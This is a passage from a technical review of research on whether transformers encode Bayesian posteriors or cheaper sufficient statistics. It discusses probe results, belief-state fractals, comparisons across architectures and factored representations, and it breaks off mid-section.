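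The argument also doesn't settle what a transformer must keep for later positions. The ideal predicted probability that the coin gives a 1 is 0.2 both before any tosses and after five tosses that include a single 1, but the posteriors are Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 12). If the next toss gives a 1, the predictions rise to 3/11 (about 0.27) and 4/16 (0.25). A recurrent network must already have stored this difference in its memory, whereas a transformer can use attention to recount the earlier tosses. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They cite a theorem that a recurrent network's memory must hold everything in the past that is relevant to the entire future, but they offer the corresponding claim for transformers as a hypothesis.

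### What the probes recovered

Linear probes test whether a simple map can recover the posterior from the embedding, which the theorem does not guarantee. Even a perfect result would be consistent with several formats in which the embedding could represent the posterior. For example, the probe that Zhang and colleagues used exponentiates the outputs of its linear map, which turns sums into products. It could therefore compute all 784 rectangle probabilities from the logarithms of 28 + 28 interval probabilities.

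The table shows what they recovered from three-layer transformers in the rectangle task, averaged over ten random seeds. The best possible accuracy in the table is calculated from the task itself. It is the probability that the smallest surviving rectangle is the true one, which happens when the points touch the outermost strip on all four sides.

| Grid spacing | Points seen | Probe accuracy | Best possible accuracy | Squared loss of the probe |
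|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 20 | 87.3% | 97.9% | 0.173 |
| Even | 50 | 99.5% | 99.99% | 0.008 |
| Uneven | 20 | 66% | 92–95% | 0.290 |
| Uneven | 50 | 88.5% | 99.7% or more | 0.159 |

The squared loss is the sum of the squared differences between the probe's 784 outputs and the exact posterior probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and close to 2 when the probe assigns probability 1 to one rectangle and the posterior assigns nearly all the probability to another.

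The main objection to these results is that the ideal observer is nearly certain. After 20 points on the even grid, an observer who considered only the smallest surviving rectangle would have a squared loss below 0.02, far better than the probe's 0.173. Most of the probe's loss must therefore come from confusing one rectangle with another, so that loss cannot show whether the network represents the ideal observer's small remaining uncertainty. It does show that the probe was not fully confident in every guess, since full confidence with a 12.7% error rate would have produced a loss of about 0.25.

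The shortfall may be due to the probe rather than the network, because the probe has about 100,000 weights and Zhang and colleagues fitted it on 19,000 sequences. They also plotted the embeddings along their two directions of greatest variation, and found that the points were arranged by the rectangle's height and the position of its centre. This pattern would be at least as consistent with a network that stores a few coordinates as with one that stores 784 probabilities.

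Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a network encodes more than a best guess. Each sequence consists of 500 draws from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are both hidden. To minimise its loss, the network should predict a mean, which for their prior is (1 + the sum of the n values)/(1 + n). This formula does not include the spread, so the network does not need it for its output, yet a linear probe recovered both the spread and the mean. Probes also recovered the moments of the posterior (its mean, variance and higher-order measures of its shape), although probes with a hidden layer recovered the higher moments more accurately. The probes still worked when the test sequences came from a wider prior centred on 5 instead of 1.

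This goes further than the sufficiency argument, which covers only what the output requires. But an untrained network might pass the same test, and the preprint reporting these results has no such comparison.

The hidden Markov experiment addresses the objection about near-certainty more directly. The state keeps changing, so the ideal forecast of the next state stays uncertain however long the sequence gets, and a probe cannot match it by predicting a single state. The probe reproduced this forecast with a squared loss of 0.011, and the loss was the same when the hidden states had more similar symbol distributions. When the probe used the embedding one position later, its accuracy on the old forecast fell from 90.8% to 66.6%. The network appears to replace its forecast at each step, as an ideal observer would.

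The squared loss for the posterior over the current state, after the latest symbol, was 0.066, six times as high as for the forecast. Part of this difference arises because the forecast is that posterior multiplied by the transition probabilities, which pull different beliefs closer together and so shrink the errors. The posterior's lead over the Viterbi state is also modest when the embedding includes the latest symbol, at about six percentage points, with standard deviations of 4 and 7 points across seeds. The Markov probes support the claim that graded probabilities are present in the activations, but they provide less evidence about whether the network encodes them more strongly than related quantities.

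### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues use the theory of optimal prediction to work out what geometric shape the beliefs should form, then look for that shape in the activations rather than relying on a good probe score alone. In their account, a good predictor learns how the process works during training, then infers which state the process is in within each sequence. This second inference can be much harder than generating the data. *Simplex progress report* (2025), from the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, makes this central to the theory. The predicted geometry comes from the way beliefs change, which is usually more complicated than the process itself.

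The set of possible beliefs can be complicated, as it is for Mess3, the process with three states and three symbols. A belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each symbol moves this point by a fixed rule. Symbol A sends the whole triangle into a smaller one with corners at about (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59), so the belief in state A is then at least 0.37. Symbols B and C send it into similar triangles toward their own corners. Each possible second symbol does the same to all three smaller triangles, which makes nine, and a third symbol makes 27. After many symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a shape made of smaller and slightly distorted copies of itself.

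The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer of a four-layer transformer to the three exact beliefs. When they plotted the map's outputs, the fractal appeared. The mean squared distance from the correct positions was 0.0004, so a typical point was off by about 0.02 in a triangle whose corners are 1.41 apart. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point landed at the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the network's loss fell.

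*Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, a 2024 LessWrong post, points out that the fractal shape is "baked into any Bayesian-ish system" that tracks the hidden state. Repeatedly applying one of three shrinking rules, chosen each time by a random symbol, traces out a fractal. Mathematicians call this a chaos game and use it to draw the Sierpinski triangle. If the activations encode the three probabilities linearly, the fractal follows from that encoding and is not a separate finding.

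The objection is correct, but the plot still rules out some alternatives. A network that used only the last symbol would produce three points, and one that used the last two would produce nine. To produce the plot's fine detail, a network must combine evidence from many symbols with roughly the right weights.

The choice of Mess3 also limits what the experiment shows. Any accurate predictor of Mess3 has to encode the belief in its output, so the experiment could have failed only if the encoding was not linear. A linear encoding was fairly likely, because belief and next-symbol probability are linear functions of each other. It was not guaranteed, because the last layer holds scores on a logarithmic scale, which the output step converts to probabilities. The match is less exact in earlier layers, where Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures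 in Transformer Representations*, found fractals that are related to the ideal one but different from it.

### When the next symbol is not enough

RRXOR, the process in which every third bit depends on whether the two before it match, is a harder test of the view. It has five hidden states but 36 possible belief states, because an observer who starts in the middle of a sequence also has to work out where the groups of three begin. Many of these belief states share a next-bit distribution, so a network doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next bit.

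Shai and colleagues found that the network distinguished these belief states, but not in the last layer. No single layer gave a good linear readout of the beliefs. When they concatenated the activations from all the layers, a linear readout recovered roughly the right arrangement of the 36 belief states. To check that this was not a side effect of the predictions, they measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the network's representation. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for these distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. On Mess3, by contrast, distances between next-symbol predictions matched the represented distances well, as the theory predicts.

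The location of the beliefs also makes sense. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next bit, so it can merge belief states that give the same prediction. Later positions can read earlier layers through attention, and the difference between two such states may affect the prediction at those positions. A network that had lost this difference in every layer would then predict less accurately.

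This result is the best evidence in the paper that networks encode the posterior and not just their next prediction, but it is less secure than the Mess3 result because the linear map could fit the data partly by chance. The map has at least 256 inputs, from four layers of 64 activations each. A context of ten symbols allows at most 2,046 binary sequences, and the rule for the third bit excludes many of those. The shuffling and cross-validation checks that would detect a chance fit were done on Mess3.

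Good prediction does not require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, that solves RRXOR perfectly without one. They conclude that the linear format is an empirical finding about networks trained by gradient descent. They also say they have not tested whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. Later intervention experiments on Mess3 address that question.

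A belief over k states needs k − 1 dimensions, so the residual stream would be too small to hold the same geometry for much larger tasks, such as board games or natural language. Shai and colleagues expect some form of compression in these cases, but do not know what information it would keep. A commenter on *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* suggests that a network with too few dimensions might store something like "peak position plus spread" instead of a full distribution.

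### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2025, study the question mainly by examining transformers' predictions. Their tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", have an exact posterior and rule out memorisation. Their main score is the entropy error.

On the bijection task, where the network must infer which outputs are still available, a transformer with 2.67 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections. The KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats, so the network's probabilities were close to the ideal ones, not just as spread out. Agarwal and colleagues wrongly describe the error as smaller than the rounding noise of single-precision arithmetic, which is actually thousands of times smaller than the error, but the match is still very close.

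In the hidden Markov task, the header of each sequence gives the transition and emission tables for five states and five symbols, so the only latent variable the network has to infer is the current state.

The paper is inconsistent about what the network learns to output. In one place the target is the next symbol, and in another it is the posterior over the current state. The target is probably the state, because the error measure compares the entropy of the network's output with the entropy of the posterior over states. The entropy of the next-symbol distribution can be far from that of the posterior. In the Mess3 example, after the symbols A and B, the posterior has an entropy of 1.20 bits and the next-symbol distribution has 1.44 bits. The transformer's output came within a ten-thousandth of a bit of the posterior's entropy, which a network that predicted symbols could not have done.

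If so, training rewarded the network directly for giving the right distribution over hidden states. This makes the result weaker evidence for the view than the experiments with ordinary next-symbol prediction, because a network that outputs the posterior has to represent it. The result does show that a small transformer can learn to run the forward algorithm, or something very close to it, on processes it has never encountered.

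The transformer was trained on sequences of 20 symbols and had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length. Without further training, its error was 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits on sequences of 50. Agarwal and colleagues report that the error grows smoothly, with no break at position 20, and take this as strong evidence that the transformer learned a procedure that works at any position. But the averages suggest a sharper change. If the first 20 positions keep their error of 0.000075 bits, the error must average about 0.037 bits over positions 21 to 30 and about 0.053 bits over positions 31 to 50. The transformer still tracks the posterior fairly well at these later positions, but its error is hundreds of times larger than in the first 20.

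Attention in the last layers mattered for these longer sequences. A variant trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but its error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 symbols and 1.79 bits at 50. The highest possible entropy for five states is 2.32 bits, so at 50 symbols the variant's output bore almost no relation to the ideal observer's. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well at the training length but compute their answers in ways that generalise very differently.

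In a further test, randomly renaming the hidden states and changing the tables in the header to match left the error almost unchanged. This shows that the network does not depend on fixed meanings for the state labels. The test is not demanding, however, because the training tables come from a distribution that treats all states alike, so a renamed process is as typical of the training data as the original.

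### Comparing architectures

Agarwal and colleagues also trained LSTMs, Mamba networks and MLPs. An LSTM is a recurrent network in which learned gates control what its memory keeps. Mamba is a more recent recurrent network in which the current input controls how the memory changes. An MLP is a plain feedforward network. Besides the two tasks above, they tested associative recall, where the network is given 64 cue-target pairs and then has to produce the target for one of the cues.

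| Network | Bijections: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models: entropy error (bits) | Associative recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

In the table comparing the networks, the transformer's error on hidden Markov models is 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported elsewhere in the paper for the same sequence length. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the table uses a smaller transformer, matched in size to the other networks, while the lower figure comes from one they optimised for the task. But they report 2.7 million weights for the "smaller" transformer and 2.68 million for the optimised one, so size cannot be the reason. The difference presumably comes from their design or training. The comparison does not show that Mamba is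 better at tracking hidden states, because Mamba has half the error of the transformer in the table but more than 300 times the error of the optimised one.

They attribute the overall pattern to the different operations the tasks require. For bijections, a network only needs to add to a record of what it has seen. For hidden Markov models, it also has to transform its belief at every step to account for a possible change of state. For associative recall, it has to find a stored item by its content, which attention does directly. On this account, the LSTM can do only the first of these operations.

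Recurrent networks may still be able to track beliefs despite the LSTM's failure. Shai and colleagues cite work by Keenan Pepper showing that recurrent networks represent the belief geometry of Mess3 and RRXOR. The probabilities in those processes are the same for every sequence, so a network can build them into its weights. In the wind tunnel, it has to take 50 new probabilities from the header of each sequence and keep applying them. The LSTM may not have learned to do this, and Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training procedure they used.

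The MLP results are even weaker evidence of what attention is needed for. The paper describes the MLP inconsistently. In one part, it receives the whole preceding sequence, and in another, it processes each position separately, in which case it could not have succeeded. Its score on bijections fits the second description. A network that ignored the context and gave each of the 20 outputs a probability of 1/20 would have an average entropy error of 1.11 bits if no input repeated within a sequence, as the task description specifies, and 1.85 bits if inputs were drawn at random and could repeat. The MLP's score is exactly 1.85 bits, and the paper's sample sequences do contain repeated inputs. The MLP therefore seems to have learned nothing from the context, and the bijection task seems to test recall of earlier pairs as well as elimination.

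On linear regression, where the latent variable is continuous, the gap was smaller. The transformer's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the ideal ones, compared with 0.22 for the MLP.

### Looking for the posterior inside the wind tunnel

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a mechanism in which the residual stream holds the belief, attention fetches the information relevant to the next update, and the feedforward part of each layer, which processes every position separately, calculates the new probabilities. Removing any one layer of the bijection transformer raised its error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. In that layer, the vectors that attention uses to look up different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. They were therefore closer to perpendicular, which would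 make it easier to keep the inputs apart.

These findings show which components the network needs, but removing a whole layer damages many kinds of computation, Bayesian or not. The evidence about how the network encodes the posterior concerns only one number, the posterior's entropy. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear probe that predicts this entropy from the residual stream, and found that the feedforward layers improved its predictions the most. They also plotted the attention outputs in the bijection task, which late in training lay along a smooth curve ordered by entropy.

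Entropy is a poor stand-in for the posterior in this task. Two sequences can leave completely different outputs available and still have the same entropy, if the number of available outputs is the same. Apart from repeated inputs, that number depends only on how many pairs the network has seen. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by position in the sequence, and a network could produce one just by counting pairs.

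## The view that transformers encode a cheaper statistic

On the rival view, transformers generally use methods as simple as counting pairs. They store quantities that attention can easily compute and that are sufficient for prediction, such as counts, averages and extremes, and later layers turn these into a prediction. Since the posterior is a function of these quantities, a probe can reconstruct it even if the network never computes it.

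### Five numbers for a rectangle

In the rectangle task, five numbers determine the posterior. Four are the extremes of the points, rounded outward to the nearest grid lines, and the fifth is the number of points, n. For the three example points, the rounded extremes are 2 and 4 along x and 4 and 6 along y, and n is 3. Any other three points with the same rounded extremes give the same 784 probabilities.

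A probe can get from a compact code to the posterior because the logarithm of the posterior is a sum. For a rectangle h that contains all the points,

log p(h | points) = −n log(width of h) − n log(height of h) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every rectangle. All other rectangles have a point beyond at least one edge, and their probability is zero.

Since Zhang and colleagues' probe ends in a softmax, the step that exponentiates and rescales, its linear map only has to get the logarithms right. Suppose the embedding recorded, for each of the six inner grid lines on each axis, whether any point lies on one side of the line and whether any lies on the other. That makes 24 yes-or-no answers, or 25 numbers with n. The linear map could then give each rectangle the score

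−n log A(h) − K × (number of edges of h with a point beyond them),

where K is a very large penalty. The score is linear in the 25 numbers, and the softmax turns it into the exact posterior, apart from an error that vanishes as K grows.

The published probe scores could come from even less. After 20 points on the even grid, the smallest surviving rectangle has nearly all the probability, and a probe could find it from the four rounded extremes L, R, B and T alone. It would give a rectangle with edges a, b, c and d the score

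K × (aL + bR + cB + dT − (a² + b² + c² + d²)/2).

Each rectangle's logit is −K/2 times the squared distance between its edges and the rounded extremes, plus a term that all rectangles share. For large K, the softmax puts all the probability on the smallest surviving rectangle. Such a probe would match the posterior far more closely than the real network's probe did.

An attention head can approximate an extreme, such as the largest x-coordinate, by averaging the points' x-coordinates with weights proportional to e⁵ˣ. For the three example points, this average is 3.58, which rounds up to the same grid line as the true maximum of 3.6. Four heads could find all four extremes, and each layer of Zhang and colleagues' network had eight heads.

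The network had too few activations to represent the posterior in the format that Shai and colleagues found for Mess3, where each probability is a linear function of the activations. A distribution over 784 options has 783 free numbers, and a linear map from 128 activations can reach only a 128-dimensional slice of that space. After 20 points, any of the 784 rectangles can be the smallest one still possible, and the resulting posterior gives zero probability to every rectangle that does not contain it. None of these 784 posteriors is a weighted sum of the others, so together they span all 783 dimensions and cannot fit in any such slice. Each also puts nearly all its weight on a different rectangle, so even the best 128-dimensional slice would capture only about a sixth of their variance.

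The table compares four codes from which the 784 probabilities follow.

| What the embedding might hold | Dimensions | How the 784 probabilities follow |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each rectangle | 783 | Directly |
| The probabilities of the 28 x-intervals and the 28 y-intervals | 54 | Multiply one from each list |
| Which inner grid lines have points on either side, and n | 25 | Linear map, then softmax |
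| The four rounded extremes and n | 5 | Compare the extremes with every rectangle, then weight by area |

### Averages and counts

When attention spreads its weight evenly, it computes an average, which does not show how many observations went into it. Six ones in ten coin tosses and three ones in five both average 0.6, but under the Beta(2, 8) prior the ideal predictions are 0.40 and 0.33. A network that averages must therefore also keep a count of the tosses to make the ideal prediction.

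*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that, in networks trained on variables that may share a hidden cause, attention combines the codes of the observed variables into one coordinate. This coordinate gives the direction of the evidence about the cause. The network obtains the number of observed variables separately, through its final normalisation step, which rescales the activation vector.

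For Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities, the useful counts are how often each symbol has followed the current one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes how two attention operations can obtain them. The first copies the previous symbol into each position, so that every position holds a pair. The second attends to pairs whose first symbol matches the current one and averages their second symbols. In A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the circuit returns frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3. The circuit is related to the induction circuits in language models, and it never lists the possible chains or weighs them against each other.

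*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports similar evidence from the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Linear probes recovered a running count together with the position in the sequence with an R² of 0.9998 in both models. For the observed frequency, which is the count divided by the number of observations, R² was only 0.904 in Qwen and 0.779 in Llama. This is as expected if the models stored the two numbers separately, because a linear map cannot divide one by the other. However, the joint score somewhat overstates how well the probe did, since a count tends to grow with position.

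### Telling the formats apart

At a given position, all four rectangle codes carry the same information, so a perfect predictor could use any of them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves the related result that any invertible linear transformation of a statistic sufficient for prediction is also sufficient. Low loss therefore cannot show which code a network uses, and neither can a successful probe if the probe can compute one code from another.

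The codes differ in how they arrange sequences. After 50 points, nearly every posterior is close to certain, so the posteriors for two different smallest rectangles are about equally far apart whether the rectangles are neighbours or lie in opposite corners. Activations that encoded these probabilities would form evenly spaced clusters, while activations that encoded the extremes would place similar rectangles close together. Zhang and colleagues' plots for 50 points seem to show similar rectangles close together. This is evidence against stored probabilities, but not against stored log-probabilities, which would also place similar rectangles near each other.

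Two other tests are to predict the activations from a candidate code, reversing the fit, and to change the prior. If small rectangles became more common, the posterior for a given sequence would change, but its extremes and count would not. If networks store the extremes, two networks trained with different priors should therefore have similar activations, at least before the layers that compute the prediction.

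### Walks on a grid

The grid-walker study used both kinds of test. It trained transformers on three variants of the walk: one that returns to its starting point, the one with two possible endpoints, and one with obstacles.

In all three variants, the future depends only on the walker's position and the time, not on the path so far. The return walk has a simple formula. Let u = x + y and v = x − y, so that every move changes both u and v by +1 or −1. With τ steps left, a move that changes them by Δu and Δv has probability

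¼ × (1 − Δu × u/τ) × (1 − Δv × v/τ).

At (2, 0) after eight steps, u and v are both 2 and τ is 12. The probabilities for the next step are 0.340 for left, 0.174 for right, and 0.243 each for up and down. There are 3,136 ways to reach that position in eight steps, and the correct prediction is the same for all of them.

The study found that the first attention layer computes the position and time in one operation. The layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the moves so far. Each move contributes the sum of two vectors, one for the type of move and one for when it occurred. Interaction between these two parts accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance in the example network. The codes for left and right lie at opposite ends of one axis, and those for up and down at opposite ends of another, so opposite moves cancel in the average. Attention therefore produces x/t and y/t, the walker's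 coordinates divided by the number of moves. After right, right, up and right, for example, the average is (3/4, 1/4).

The average of the timing vectors depends only on t and so acts as a clock. It is close to a linear function of log t, although a second component makes up about 6% of its variance. Together, x/t, y/t and log t are a sufficient statistic for what the walker may do next.

The researchers averaged the activations after attention, which had at least 32 dimensions, over all paths to the same position at the same time. A linear map in the reverse direction, from the three numbers to these averages, had an R² of 0.86 to 0.99, so the numbers explain most of the variation in the averages. Because of the averaging, this score doesn't measure how much the activations vary from path to path. The evidence that the network discards the order of moves is its uniform attention weights.

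The comparison between variants resembles the test with a changed prior. The study measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. After attention but before the feedforward step, well-trained networks from different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97, no lower than networks trained on the same variant. One-layer networks trained with obstacles were the least similar group, but still scored above 0.72. The feedforward step then made the activations more specific to each variant. For example, similarity between networks trained on the return walk and the one-layer obstacle networks fell from 0.82 to 0.43. Before the feedforward step, a linear probe recovered the three numbers at held-out positions with an R² of at least 0.84 across 36 transformers. After it, the R² in the obstacle networks fell to between 0.08 and 0.75.

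The two-endpoint walk matters most for the dispute because its endpoint is a latent variable, and an ideal observer would keep a posterior over it. Yet after attention, the activations of networks trained on this walk were arranged almost the same way as those of networks trained on the return walk, where the endpoint is fixed. At that stage the activations seem to record the walker's position and the time, and the feedforward step has to compute what these imply about the endpoint.

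The study's recurrent networks show that a model can predict well without this arrangement. Except for some of the smallest on the obstacle walk, they reached the same near-optimal loss. Linear probes could recover the three numbers from the networks' memory, but predicting the memory from the numbers gave an R² of only 0.48 to 0.79. The numbers were therefore mixed with other variation, and no separate stage held them. A recurrent network can update its memory after every move, whereas attention makes averages easy to compute.

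The study's limitations affect how far this generalises. Each move changes the position in a known way, so the simplest description of the process is also what an optimal predictor needs. The paper proposes processes with hidden states as a further test. The study did not test the networks on a different distribution. The analysis also relied on exact formulas for the predictions, and analysing more complex data would require some way to break the distribution into manageable parts.

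### Belief updates without recursion

The exact belief update for Mess3's hidden state is recursive. To compute the belief after the fifth symbol, the forward algorithm uses the belief after the fourth, which depends on the belief after the third. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it can't use its result at one position to compute the next. A deeper network could chain a few updates, one per layer, but not one for every symbol in a long sequence.

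Piotrowski and colleagues studied what a transformer with a single layer does instead. They propose that attention performs a constrained update, in which every symbol contributes a correction as if the observer had seen no other symbol:

constrained belief in s = 1/3 + Σ [P(current state is s | that symbol alone) − 1/3],

where the sum runs over all symbols so far. The correction from a symbol k steps back is (1 − 3x)ᵏ times what it was when the symbol arrived. The whole expression is a weighted sum of one vector per symbol, which is what attention can compute.

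The next table compares the constrained and exact beliefs after A and then B, for one version of Mess3 that Piotrowski and colleagues studied and for the version used earlier.

| Version of Mess3 | Update | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.6, x = 0.15 | Exact | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |
| | Constrained | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| α = 0.85, x = 0.05 | Exact | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
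| | Constrained | 0.514 | 0.630 | −0.145 |

The constrained update is a good approximation when the symbols are only moderately informative, but when they are very informative, the separate corrections overshoot and give state C a negative "probability". This may be related to why the activations after attention matched the formula closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range.

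The constrained beliefs form the second, inexact fractal that Piotrowski and colleagues found in these networks. This fractal appears after attention, and the feedforward step then transforms it into the exact one. The researchers do not have a formula for this transformation.

The theory also predicts that attention weights depend only on a symbol's distance, not on which symbol it is, and shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x per step. In the version with x = 0.15, the weights shrank by a factor of about 0.55 per step, as predicted. The vectors that attention collects should be parallel for all occurrences of the same symbol, and they were, pointing towards the three corners of the belief triangle. Where the attention weight was unusually large, the vector was correspondingly short, also as predicted.

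The most striking prediction is that a single attention head is not enough when the state changes often. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the state always changes, so an A one step ago is evidence against state A now, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. A single head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse, and they formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry. With two heads, the network used one for odd distances and the other for even distances, with vectors pointing in opposite directions. Its geometry closely matched the exact one.

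Not all of these were predicted in advance. Piotrowski and colleagues adopted the formula after observing that attention decayed by about 1 − 3x per step, then derived the other relations from the formula. The need for a second head is stronger evidence, because it follows from a limit on what attention can do and they tested it by changing the architecture. Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why the input vectors at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the one they predicted.

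The formula also probably does not cover every process. In RRXOR, a single bit changes the odds on the state immediately after it, but on its own it gives no information about later states. Every correction from an earlier symbol is therefore zero, so a network that followed the formula could not use earlier symbols to infer the current state. The useful evidence is in combinations of bits, which the formula misses because it adds up each symbol's contribution separately.

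In both Mess3 and the grid walks, attention computes a weighted average of the codes for each symbol. The weights are uniform for the walks, where old moves matter as much as new ones, and decrease with age for Mess3, where older evidence matters less. The exact belief appears in the Mess3 networks only after a further step, near an output that requires it.

### Separate beliefs for separate parts

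The belief-state researchers have their own account of compact coding. Adam Shai, who led the original belief-state study, is also the lead author of *Transformers learn factored representations*, which trained transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were instances of the Bloch Walk, a generalised hidden Markov model with a three-dimensional hidden state and four symbols. Each combination of the five symbols became one token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and nothing in a token shows that it has parts.

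A joint belief over all five three-state processes has 3⁵ = 243 components, which must sum to one, so it varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. If the processes are independent, the joint belief is the product of the separate ones, so storing them separately loses no information.

Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint representation would have needed 135. The beliefs about different processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main network had only 120 dimensions per position, too few to hold the full joint belief, but lack of space does not explain the result, because networks with up to 480 dimensions behaved similarly.

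To test whether networks tend to keep a separate belief about each process even when this loses information, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the processes depend on each other. Suppose an observer thinks the last token is equally likely to be real or random. If it is real, two processes are both in state 1. If it is random, each is in state 1 with probability 0.5, independently. Each process is then in state 1 with probability 0.75, and the probability that both are is 0.625. Two separate beliefs of 0.75 cannot express this because they imply a joint probability of 0.75² = 0.5625.

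At every noise level tested, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near ten when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually used more dimensions and predicted better. The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias toward separate beliefs, which they abandon only when doing so keeps reducing the loss.

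The result has two weaknesses as evidence about beliefs. First, counting the dimensions that explain 95% of the variance could miss information about correlations in the other 5%. Second, as the paper notes, each process's belief corresponds one-to-one to its next-symbol distribution. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of five log-probabilities, which needs only 12 dimensions, so the output layer alone favours a factored format. A network that stored only its predictions could therefore also look factored.

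This account narrows the dispute, because a compact code can still consist of beliefs. The remaining question is whether the stored quantities are probabilities of hidden states or simpler summaries, such as counts and positions, from which those probabilities can be calculated. Recurrent networks again differed somewhat. Their activations were always closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, but the variance spread over more dimensions in larger networks.

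### Forcing a network to infer the latent variable

If standard transformers rely on easily computed statistics, one might expect them to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested a common version of this argument. Attention resembles kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input by averaging the outputs of similar examples. On this argument, averaging works on the training distribution but fails outside it. Suppose y = 2x and all the examples have x between −1 and 1. For a new input of 3, the correct output is 6, but no weighted average of the examples' outputs can exceed 2. A network that inferred the slope could multiply it by 3 to get 6.

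The study compared a standard transformer with one that could not take this shortcut. In the modified network, one part compresses the examples into a short vector, the bottleneck. Another part receives the bottleneck and the new input but cannot attend to the examples. It therefore has to rely on a summary of the task, and the latent variable is the natural summary. The two networks had similar numbers of weights, and both predicted the output for a single new input, not every next token in a sequence.

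The tasks included linear and nonlinear regression, classification, visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, and real data on how switching off genes affects cells. For regression and classification, the out-of-distribution tests used inputs spread three times as widely as in training. For the puzzles and gene data, the tests used combinations of latent components that had not occurred together in training.

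Both designs performed about equally well on familiar data, and the bottleneck gave no general advantage on unfamiliar data. In regression, all networks did much worse on unfamiliar data, though the standard transformer's performance dropped slightly less. Both designs generalised fairly well in classification and on the new combinations.

Either the bottleneck had failed to capture the latent variable, or the rest of the network had failed to use it. Mittal and colleagues found strong evidence for the second explanation. A linear probe could read the true latent variable from the bottleneck in most tasks, although less well in nonlinear regression and some classification tasks. Explicitly training the bottleneck to encode the latent variable barely helped. But when the prediction part was replaced with the true formula, such as multiplying the inferred weights by the input in linear regression,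 the networks solved most of the tasks out of distribution. Nonlinear regression was the exception, perhaps because its latent variable, the weights of another neural network, is too hard to infer from the examples.

Poor out-of-distribution generalisation is not good evidence that a network failed to infer the latent variable. A network can infer the slope correctly and still fail at an input of 3 because it has learned to multiply only over the range it saw in training. The experiments show that preventing the standard transformer from taking the shortcut was not enough to make it generalise, but they do not show that it took the shortcut.

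The bottleneck did make the networks easier to interpret. When Mittal and colleagues edited it to represent a different latent value, the predictions changed as they should. They found no activations in the standard transformer that they could edit in the same way. Either the transformer had no single place that held the latent variable, or their search missed it.

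## The view that training data decides between inference and recall

A posterior depends on a prior, and a network can learn its prior only from training. A third view therefore focuses on the number of distinct latent values in the training data. A network trained on few values can store them in its weights and work out which one produced the current sequence, which amounts to recall. A network trained on many values may instead infer the value from the sequence alone, as though any value in a wider family were possible. Both strategies are Bayesian inference, but with different priors.

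### Two observers of the same points

Suppose the program that draws points uses only 13 of the 784 rectangles. The list observer knows these 13 and gives each a prior of 1/13. The wide observer knows only that the rectangle lies on the grid and gives all 784 the same prior. As before, both weight each candidate that contains all the points by A(h)⁻ⁿ. They differ only in which rectangles count as candidates.

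In the worked example, 120 of the 784 rectangles contained the three points, so a random list of 13 rectangles would include about two of those on average. If the two are 1–5 × 3–6, with area 12, and 0–6 × 4–7, with area 18, the smaller one is (18/12)³ = 3.4 times as probable, and the list observer gives them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The chance that the next point falls inside 2–4 × 4–6 is then 0.77 × 4/12 + 0.23 × 4/18 = 0.31, compared with the wide observer's answer of 0.58.

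If the hidden rectangle is in fact 2–4 × 4–6, which is not on the list, more points make the disagreement worse.

| Points seen | Wide observer | List observer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 20, with the same extremes | 0.9996 | 0.33 |

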